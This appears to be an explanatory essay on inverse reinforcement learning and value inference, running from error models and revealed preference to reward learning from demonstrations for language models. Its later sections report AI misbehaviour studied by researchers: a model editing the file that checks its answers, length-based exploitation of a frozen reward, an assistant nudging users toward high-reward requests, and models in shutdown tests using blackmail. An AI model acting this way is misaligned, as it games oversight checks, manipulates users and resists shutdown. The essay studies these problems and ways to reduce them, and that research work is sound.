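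With known rewards, learning the planner raised the average score by about 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann assumption. With the near-optimal start, the gain was about 7 points. Learning the planner helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where doing so with known rewards raised the score from about 76% to 99%. When demonstrators were biased but made no random errors, learning the planner did no better overall than wrongly assuming that they planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest that these demonstrators usually still reached the best square. A machine that has located that square can collect nearly all the reward, but few human goals can be inferred so easily from where a person ends up.

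Using a neural network as the planner also reduced the reward recovered. With a perfect demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This part of the result may be out of date, since it reflects the planning networks of the time.

The assumption that people plan "in the same way" in similar environments is a deeper problem. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said he couldn't formalize it. A planner with a separate rule for every map still technically counts as one planner, as would our chess player if they played well only for money. The experiment relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. By then Shah also viewed the Boltzmann model more favourably, though he still expected people's systematic mistakes to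 make its inferences wrong.

### With a complete record of behaviour

Christiano makes a related argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of observations. The "easy" problem is to produce any reasonable account of what this person wants, even a rough one. He considered the general case wide open.

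Asking the chess player "Do you want to win?" would give the learner no new information, because the table already contains their answer, along with the answers they would give after a bad defeat, after a few drinks or to a differently worded question. The learner would still have to decide which answers to believe.

Christiano's main point is that the usual test of a model, predictive accuracy, doesn't apply here, because a perfectly accurate model of the chess player would lose every game. To do better on the player's behalf, a machine has to discard the player's mistakes. A model of the player's errors identifies those mistakes, so for Christiano it is "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Two error models can predict the same moves but classify different ones as mistakes, and more data won't show which model is right.

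He doubts that anyone could easily write down the right error model. He argues that people's decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He thinks a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we were asking about. Cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

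Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. A driver going from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple error model is good enough. Christiano doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

Although an error model is a choice, some choices are better than others. Treating a groan as a sign of disappointment and treating it as a sign of delight are both normative assumptions, but hardly anyone would defend the second. It is difficult to find enough assumptions as defensible as the first to cover cases where people's judgements are less clear.

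### Where the assumptions could come from

One source is a situation in which people's aims are obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on players serving in a game, where a win is counted as 1 and a loss as 0. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer from the players' choices what they think will happen next. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Winning £200 may not be twice as good as winning £100, but two tickets give twice the chance of the same prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. The expected-utility condition is itself an assumption about how people ought to value risks.

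*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses examples with known rewards, so a program can learn how behaviour relates to reward without a researcher specifying it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. It simulated 80 journeys for each of 215 combinations of strengths for three such simplifications, and reliably recovered the strengths from the journeys. However, the program was given the reward. The paper leaves inferring the reward and the biases together, and more tests on people, to future work.

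All these methods have to assume that what they learn in situations where a person's aims are known also holds in situations where they aren't. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, we may learn little about how someone chooses a career from how they serve in tennis.

Another approach is to model what the person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) asks how much a learner could infer from a person's ratings, given an exact model of how that person forms beliefs about what an AI system has done. Suppose a robot cleans a living room and a bedroom, but its owner sees only the living room and assumes that the bedroom is in the same state. The owner gives a score of 5 when the living room is clean and 0 when it isn't. Without a model of the owner's beliefs,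 a learner would infer that the living room is worth 5 and the bedroom nothing. With the correct model, it could infer only that the two rooms are worth 5 together, which could mean 4 and 1, or 1 and 4. The paper calls what remains unknown the *ambiguity*. A second camera would remove the ambiguity in this example, provided the belief model is right.

A more general assumption from cognitive science is that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower. Many apparent biases would then be sensible shortcuts. Mindermann and Armstrong object that the assumption is extremely difficult to apply. It also tends to treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly wrong.

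People's own judgements about mistakes may be the richest source of information about their biases, but there are far too many to list by hand. A language model trained on human writing could supply many of them, because that writing includes many descriptions of people regretting what they did. The model would also learn the writers' disagreements, so the designer would still have to decide whose view of a mistake should count.

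Experience doesn't always correct a person's biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises work on imperfect demonstrators for assuming that their errors come from temporary exploration or learning and disappear with more data. Confirmation bias, for example, can make people learn more from good results than from bad ones. Suppose that after each good meal at a restaurant, someone's estimate of the chance of a good meal moves 40% of the way towards 100%, but after each bad meal it moves only 10% of the way towards zero. If half the meals are good, the estimate settles at around 80%, however often they go. A learning algorithm that expected the error to fade would treat the hundredth visit as an informed choice. A language model may not correct the error either, because according to the paper, models trained to win users' immediate approval tend to mirror what those users already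 assume.

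## Do a person's choices show what they value?

Even if a learner could correct for every mistake a person makes, the reward it inferred would only describe what the person would choose without those mistakes. That may still differ from what the person values. Economists were arguing about this difference long before IRL existed.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of *revealed preference*, which holds that someone who takes x when they could have had y reveals a preference for x over y. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent them with a utility function without asking what goes on in the person's head. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that IRL inherits this approach.

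### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the same guest would have taken one. Let x stand for taking nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second. The guest's choices are then

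C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y},

where C gives what the guest picks from the options in brackets. This breaks a standard requirement called *condition α*, that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The guest picks y from three options but not from two. The choices also break Samuelson's *weak axiom*, because the first reveals a preference for nothing over the apple and the second reveals the reverse.

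This guest's choices make sense for someone who likes apples and has good manners. But a learner whose only feature was whether the guest took an apple would record one choice for apples and one against, and might infer that the guest doesn't care about apples.

A menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would decline if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The extra option changes what the visitor believes about the host. Sen also wrote in the 1970s about *commitment*, which leads people to do what they think is right even when they expect to be worse off for it. A learner that took every choice as a sign of what benefits the chooser would misread these people too.

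### Describing the apple differently

The simplest fix is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different options. The guest then prefers taking an apple and leaving one to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, which is consistent. In IRL, the designer would add a feature for emptying the basket and let the learner give it a large negative weight.

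But this repair can make any set of choices consistent. If the description of each option includes the menu it came from, no option ever appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. As a result, a choice from one menu gives no evidence about choices from any other. Someone has to decide which differences between menus matter, because the choices alone don't settle it. For example, two learners can both fit the guest's behaviour at dinner but disagree about what the guest will do at home alone with one apple. A learner with a feature for emptying the basket predicts that the guest won't eat the apple, while a learner with a feature for leaving none for other people predicts that the guest will.

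*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) keeps the original options and states the norm separately, as a list of menus, each paired with an option forbidden on that menu. A choice only has to be the best of the permitted options. Here the norm forbids taking the apple (y) when the only alternative is taking nothing (x). Taking nothing is then the only permitted option, so it reveals no preference, and the choice from the fuller basket reveals that the guest would rather have an apple than nothing.

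This is a sensible reading of the guest, but it depends on knowing the norm. Bossert and Suzumura deliberately allow almost any norm, including one that forbids everything the guest didn't choose. Under that norm, any behaviour would count as rational and none of it would reveal a preference, just as we could explain any game of chess by assuming an indifferent planner. The learner has to get the right norm from somewhere else, such as knowledge of table manners.

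### Purifying preferences

Manners can't explain every inconsistency. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Another group received the mug first and decided whether to sell it back at various prices. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

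Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. In *preference purification*, they try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and measure the person's welfare by how well those corrected preferences are satisfied. One version discards choices that people made when something impaired their attention or self-control. Another models the bias, then removes it. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's aversion to losses and distorted sense of probability, resets both to the values they would have in a perfectly rational chooser, and follows the corrected model. In IRL terms, the doctor separates a planner from a reward, and takes the normative assumption from a theory of rational choice.

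The usual explanation for the mug prices is that people feel losses more strongly than gains. If a loss counts 2.28 times as much as a gain, someone who values the mug at $3.12 will ask $7.12 to give it up. Removing the aversion to losses gives a purified value of $3.12. But this assumes that people value the mug accurately when they think of it as a gain. One could also argue that people underestimate things they have never owned, and that the true value is $7.12. If a stranger offered $5 for the mug, a household robot should sell it if the true value is $3.12 and keep it if the true value is $7.12. Infante and colleagues stress that the inconsistency doesn't show which price is the mistake.

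Their main objection is that purification assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists have studied the shell, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has superb intelligence, memory and self-control, and knows everything ever published, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to pick the cream cake if it is prominently displayed. SuperReasoner might be too, because seeing the cake might make him want it, which isn't an error of logic or a gap in his knowledge. If so, removing Joe's errors wouldn't uncover a single, consistent preference about cake.

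Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Customers who pay too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing would rather pay less for the same product. Here prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's psychology, but nothing similar exists for choices about mugs or cake.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than how the person reasons. Purified preferences could then be a more coherent version of the preferences someone already has, without assuming a hidden agent. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't help the robot with the mug, since either price could belong to a coherent set of preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that every method of correcting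 preferences has to use normative concepts from outside those preferences.

### Four things a machine could try to learn

If neither raw nor purified choices are adequate, we need to decide what a value learner should learn. Suppose the smoker who wants to quit asks a household robot to order cigarettes. The robot would act differently under each of four accounts of what it should learn.

| What the robot should follow | What it would probably do |
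|---|---|
| The smoker's actual preferences | Order the cigarettes |
| What the smoker would want with full information and reflection | Not order them |
| The feelings attached to the smoker's concepts | Depends on whether the smoker enjoys cigarettes or only craves them |
| The norms for a good assistant | Mention the plan to quit, then respect the smoker's answer |

One argument for using *actual preferences* is humility. Thoma (2020) credits orthodox welfare economics with being modest about what is in other people's interests, and a robot would need to be very confident in its own judgment to overrule its owner's shopping list. But a person's actual preferences can conflict, as when a smoker orders cigarettes today and throws the packet away tomorrow. A preference also doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it gives little guidance when circumstances change. Sotala gives the example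 of American law, which once held that landowners controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have reached that decision. It would have needed to know why they wanted to own the air to see that a passing plane did them little harm.

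*Informed preferences* allow for the fact that people often want things because of false beliefs and are usually glad to be corrected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this account as a partial solution, and also suggest that a learner should give more weight to decisions a person has thought about for longer. However, nobody can observe the fully informed smoker, so the robot has to predict what this person would want. SuperReasoner suggests that the prediction might still depend on where the cigarettes were on the shelf. Reflection could also lead to more than one result. Sotala notes that when someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken, so the order in which they consider dilemmas could affect what they end up believing.

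Even a unique answer might not describe what is good for the person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that satisfying someone's preferences doesn't constitute well-being, however informed and rational those preferences are, since people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. He still thinks that preferences are often good evidence of well-being. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had treated Hausman as a supporter of purification, but in *On the Econ within* (2016) they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse it.

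### Values as feelings about concepts

Sotala looks for values in the mechanism that produces preferences. He starts from reinforcement learning, where a situation's value depends on the rewards it leads to later. He suggests that the brain groups situations that lead to similar rewards under a common concept, and that the concept takes on a positive or negative feeling, called *affect*. In his account, human values are these concepts with affect attached. For example, someone who has often enjoyed the company of friends comes to value friendship for its own sake. A value learner would first map what a person finds rewarding, then map the feelings attached to their concepts, and finally use both to predict how the person would rank new situations.

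This account can explain cases where choices alone are misleading. In one experiment, children pointed to a tray of either two or five treats, knowing that they would receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats and so got only two. Judging by the outcome alone, we would conclude, absurdly, that they preferred fewer treats. The account also uses evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Sotala gives priority to liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

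Feelings of this kind may not all be values. To show how affect spreads between concepts, Sotala describes a person with a fear of snakes who starts to avoid zoos, and then any situation that might lead to an invitation to a zoo. By his definition, avoiding such invitations has become one of this person's values, although the person may badly want to be rid of the fear. That wish also has a feeling attached, so the map would contain both the wish and the avoidance without showing which one the machine should act on. Sotala admits that his framework doesn't fully explain inner conflict and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. A machine would also need evidence about feelings, which a record of behaviour supplies only indirectly.

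### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences from something deeper, but they think of it as values and reasons. They model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then acts. The second step can fail, and they give the example of someone who could stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. An extra £100 for moving probably wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the person were indifferent.

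A reward function can't represent such a gap, because it gives each option a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A learner that treated the emigrant's hesitation as a tie would recommend moving for the £100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept reward learning for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but not as a general account of what someone values.

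They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to follow the norms of its role. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable lives is better. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. An assistant could follow these norms and help the emigrant think the decision through without working out which country they "really" prefer.

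The machine then has much less to infer, but this approach requires an agreed set of norms, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to society to decide. Part of the original problem also remains, because the robot has to know a smoker's values to tell when the smoker's request conflicts with them.

### People who change, and machines that change them

All four accounts are harder to apply to someone whose values are changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt to what is available, learn new facts, find out what they enjoy, and sometimes try to change their tastes. The informed-preference account can deal with new facts, but someone who takes up the cello to appreciate music more deeply isn't correcting a false belief. A machine that served only this person's present tastes might cancel the tedious lessons, but serving their future tastes could justify pushing them into almost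 anything they would come to like. To average the two, someone would have to decide how much each stage of a life should count. Adaptation is also a problem because people who have long been oppressed may stop wanting what they can't have.

The learner may itself change a person's values. Sotala suggests that if reflection has no single correct end point, a machine might nudge someone towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy, as long as the nudge was acceptable under the person's existing values. The same test would rule out rewriting someone's brain against their values to make them happier. The test works well for one large change but less well for many small ones. Each nudge alters the values used to judge the next, so a hundred approved nudges could leave the person with values they would have rejected at the start. Testing every nudge against the original values would prevent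 this, but it would also hold people to values they had outgrown.

A machine could have an incentive to influence people without anyone intending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward depends on the current request and adds up over all requests. If it typically gets a reward of 9 for recommending a film and 4 for completing a tax return, it can increase its total reward by persuading its user to ask about films. They propose an assistant that ranks the possible results of any given series of requests but has no preference between different series. This assistant would have no reason to prefer one request to another, although they say it is unclear how to build it at scale.

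### Learning several values at once

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn people's values separately instead of combining them in one reward from the start. In their example, a driver chooses between two routes and cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

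| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value they care about more. A learner given only this choice might infer that the driver cares mostly about sustainability.

In this method, a program first learns what each value means in a particular setting from pairs of examples, each labelled with how much better one example is than the other on that value alone. It then applies a version of maximum entropy IRL to an agent's behaviour to find how much weight the agent gives each value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention rewards with several components as one way to model their three steps. But here the weights are fixed and the program adds up the results, so the emigrant's dilemma can't arise because any two options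 are either ranked or tied.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the first, firefighters balanced professional caution against saving lives whatever the risk, and the program recovered the weights they gave these two values almost exactly. In the second, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network. The program learned to choose the same routes as every simulated driver, but it didn't always recover their weights. The last column shows how often it correctly ranked pairs of random routes.

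| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the program infers a positive weight for it. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so the routes don't show which of the two matters to the driver. On a new road where the two conflicted, a machine using the inferred weights would accept a delay of one unit to save just over three units of fuel, while the driver would accept no delay. Naming the values makes the result easier to read but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

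The data were also unusually good. In the first stage, a formula based on the true rewards produced the labels, and in the second, the program had each agent's complete policy instead of a limited number of recordings. The researchers had built the simulated agents to weigh a fixed list of values in fixed proportions. The tests therefore show that the method can often recover values of this form when they exist, but provide no evidence that people's values have this form.

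Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone understands each value roughly the same way, and they acknowledge that this can fail. To some people fairness means balanced give and take, and to others an equal share of the work. If the program learned a single meaning for both groups, it could record a disagreement about what fairness is as a difference in how much people care about it.

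## What do demonstrations teach today's language models?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to answer people well. Demonstrations are usually used in the second stage, as answers written by a person or another model. The terms of IRL are easy to apply here. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, treat the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action and the language model as the policy. One can also treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

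*Supervised fine-tuning*, the usual way to train on written answers, raises the probability that the model gives each demonstrated answer. This is behaviour cloning, and it has the familiar weakness that small errors can build up, because the model continues the expert's text during training but its own text in use. Fine-tuning also produces no reward function to inspect or to score new answers with.

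### Comparisons as evidence about a reward

Developers also show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. This is reward inference under Boltzmann rationality with only two options. With β set to 1, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, A's reward must be higher by about 1.39.

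That is the same figure the Boltzmann learner reached for the smoker who wanted to quit, and it can mislead in the same way. Suppose A is a confident answer that contains a mistake, and B is a correct answer that expresses some doubt. If most people miss the mistake, the reward model learns to score A higher. The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise, so it can't distinguish a group in which everyone picks A four times in five from a group in which four people in five always pick A.

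*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) makes the same assumption about how people choose but has no separate reward model. It uses the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as that answer's reward.

A developer who has demonstrations but no comparisons can create comparisons by treating each expert answer as better than an answer from the model. Wiliński and colleagues point out that a flexible enough reward then ranks answers by how much more often the expert writes them than the model does. Suppose the expert gives a short answer without a warning 60% of the time and one with a warning 30% of the time, while the model gives them 60% and 10% of the time. The reward is higher for the answer with the warning, although the expert usually leaves the warning out. Like the guessed weights in the three-lane example, the reward measures what the learner's behaviour still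 lacks.

### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński and colleagues' own method, PARED, limits the reward to a short list of named features. It works in four steps.

1. Describe each answer with eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of the text that belong to five automatically generated topics, and the length.
2. Fit a classifier that separates the demonstrations from the model's own answers, using the features, their squares and their products in pairs.
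3. Train the model by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration as the reward, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
4. Refit the classifier on the model's recent answers and repeat.

Abbeel and Ng's loop has the same structure as PARED's, but their linear reward could match only the average of each feature. PARED also uses squares and products of the features, so it can capture, for example, that the expert writes at length on some topics and briefly on others.

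In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions, with a separate classifier for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie and was excluded from the win rate.

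| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – |

PARED improved the fine-tuned model using only demonstrations that the model had already trained on. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did almost as well without fine-tuning as with it. In the last row, the researchers dropped the classifier and rewarded the average of the two scores directly. This did worse than fine-tuning alone, which suggests that the demonstrations contained useful information about how to combine the features. But in a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, another small model, rewarding the average directly won 75.9% of the time and PARED only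 61.8%.

The classifier was less useful for choosing among finished answers. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one beat a randomly chosen alternative 58.2% of the time. For the adult audience the figure was 54.1%, which could be due to chance. Yet the classifiers scored a demonstration higher than one of the model's answers 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

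A second reason, suggested by another of their results, is that much of what the classifier learned was probably how to tell one model's writing from another's. Its success rate was 88% when different models wrote the two sets of answers, but 68% when GPT-5.1 wrote both, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without.

No person took part in the experiment. One model wrote the demonstrations, a second scored them for helpfulness and a third judged the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model can pick up GPT-5.1's style for a given audience, but it can't show whether the reward captures anything a person values. Two of the eight features also include the scoring model's judgement of what counts as helpful or harmless, which didn't come from the demonstrations. The result is puzzling even as a test of imitation, because when PARED followed fine-tuning,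 the model's features moved further from those of the demonstrations while its win rate went up.

### When a long answer looks like an expert's

Wiliński and colleagues also tested what happens without step 4. They fitted the classifiers once to a fine-tuned model's answers and then froze them. Length had a positive weight for both audiences, so longer answers tended to score as more expert. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but during training the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. For an adult reader, this increase in length multiplies the classifier's odds that an expert wrote the answer by about ten, ignoring the terms that combine length with other features.

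By the end, the frozen classifiers ranked the model's answers above real demonstrations more than 90% of the time. The model achieved this by writing nearly three times as much as the experts on average. Because the classifiers were frozen, they couldn't learn to penalize the extra length.

Refitting the classifiers largely stopped this. Once the model's answers became longer than the expert's, length became evidence against them, and their average length settled at about 650 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked. The figures are win rates against the starting model after fine-tuning and PARED.

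| Features | Frozen classifiers | Refitted classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for making that second kind of repair routine. They object that current methods mix what a model learns about good behaviour into its other parameters, so developers can't correct it without retraining or reuse it in the next model. They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, without running a policy, and keeping it separate so that people can inspect and edit it. Automated attackers would search this reward for mistakes, a human expert would review the most important ones, and each correction would have to withstand further attacks and pass a set of known good cases before it took effect. For language models, they suggest building the reward on features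 that another program extracts from text.

They propose this without testing it on a language model. The length experiment gives it some support, because deleting one feature made a frozen reward nearly as good as a refitted one. It also shows the main danger, which is that a reward learned without observing the policy that will maximise it can look sensible until that policy exploits a flaw. The flaw was easy to see here because the feature had a name and a large weight, but features that a program extracts may be much harder to interpret.

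### Recovering a reward that the researchers chose

GPT-5.1's instructions did not include a reward function, so nobody could check PARED's reward against the truth. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had been able to make such a check in an experiment reported in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two very small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated the trained models as demonstrators and used a max-margin method, in the tradition of Abbeel and Ng and of maximum margin planning, to reconstruct that reward. The method looks for a reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones.

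On held-out sentences, the reconstructed rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also used these rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the reconstructed reward and to 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

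However, the researchers gave the method examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which specified the property to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown objective wouldn't have examples sorted that way. The researchers also saved a reward at each of 60 stages of training and found eight that classified about equally well but differed in emphasis. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Because there was a single original reward, these differences show what the data left undetermined. Joselowitz and colleagues consider the variety a strength because it could reflect differences in human preferences, but it can't do so in this experiment.

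### Expert answers without the expert's reasoning

A written answer often leaves out how the expert reached it. Copying finished solutions gives a model little practice at finding them, and many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this with RARO, a method that uses IRL. The model reasons freely before answering. A critic then sees its answer next to the expert's, without knowing which is which, and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the model earns one when the critic picks its answer. One language model plays both roles.

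The researchers compared RARO with fine-tuning on the same expert answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning that used an automatic checker.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General maths problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Write a poem that a judge prefers to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

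On the number puzzle, the model learned to try combinations, notice that a total was too high, and go back, although no demonstration contained such a search. On the maths problems, fine-tuning scored slightly below the untrained model's 44.2%. Without the critic's own reasoning, a smaller model's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about what fine-tuning achieved.

In mathematics, the answer that looks like the expert's is nearly always correct, so a critic that tries to identify the expert's answer rewards correctness. But a poem can resemble an expert's in ways that have little to do with its quality. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the last row of the table again measures quality as judged by a model.

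When an automatic checker exists, demonstrations can show a model how to satisfy it. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues train a model with a method they call VARL. The reward is a classifier's probability that the answer is a demonstration, multiplied by 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and by 0 if it fails.

They first tested it on bugs in computer programs, using human-written fixes as the demonstrations. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small, as the people had. Training on the check alone was about as accurate, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Training on the classifier alone kept the changes small but didn't make more of them correct, since the demonstrations show the size of an edit but not why it works.

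For stories, the demonstrations came from people on Reddit, and the "check" was whether a language model rated the story above a human one. When Damani and colleagues trained on this check alone, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human stories. VARL's stories were closer to the human mix of tones, and their win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. But VARL also depended on the choice of features. When the classifier was given full stories instead of summaries of their plot, style and tone, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training.

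The third test was a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

The classifier formula shows why a few bad demonstrations didn't spoil the result. An ideal classifier scores each kind of answer by the probability that it came from the demonstrator, which is the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the model's. The demonstrator cheats 10% of the time. If the model cheats half the time, a cheat scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest answer scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If the model cheats only 1% of the time, a cheat scores 0.91 and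 an honest answer 0.48. An ideal classifier would pull the model towards the demonstrator's 10%. The real one didn't, but the method doesn't guarantee that a model will cheat less than the demonstrator.

### Showing and explaining

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in tests with fictional scenarios. In one, a model about to be shut down found evidence of an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to behave this way.

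The researchers first generated tens of thousands of cases that resembled the tests, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations, all transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers to the same kind of case with an extra instruction, such as to be honest or respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still acted rightly in these answers, but now it also discussed the ethics of its choice. In a third set, a user faced the dilemma, and the AI gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

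| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, right action with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in a broader automated check for misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. The advice data worked mainly because, in a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant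 part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

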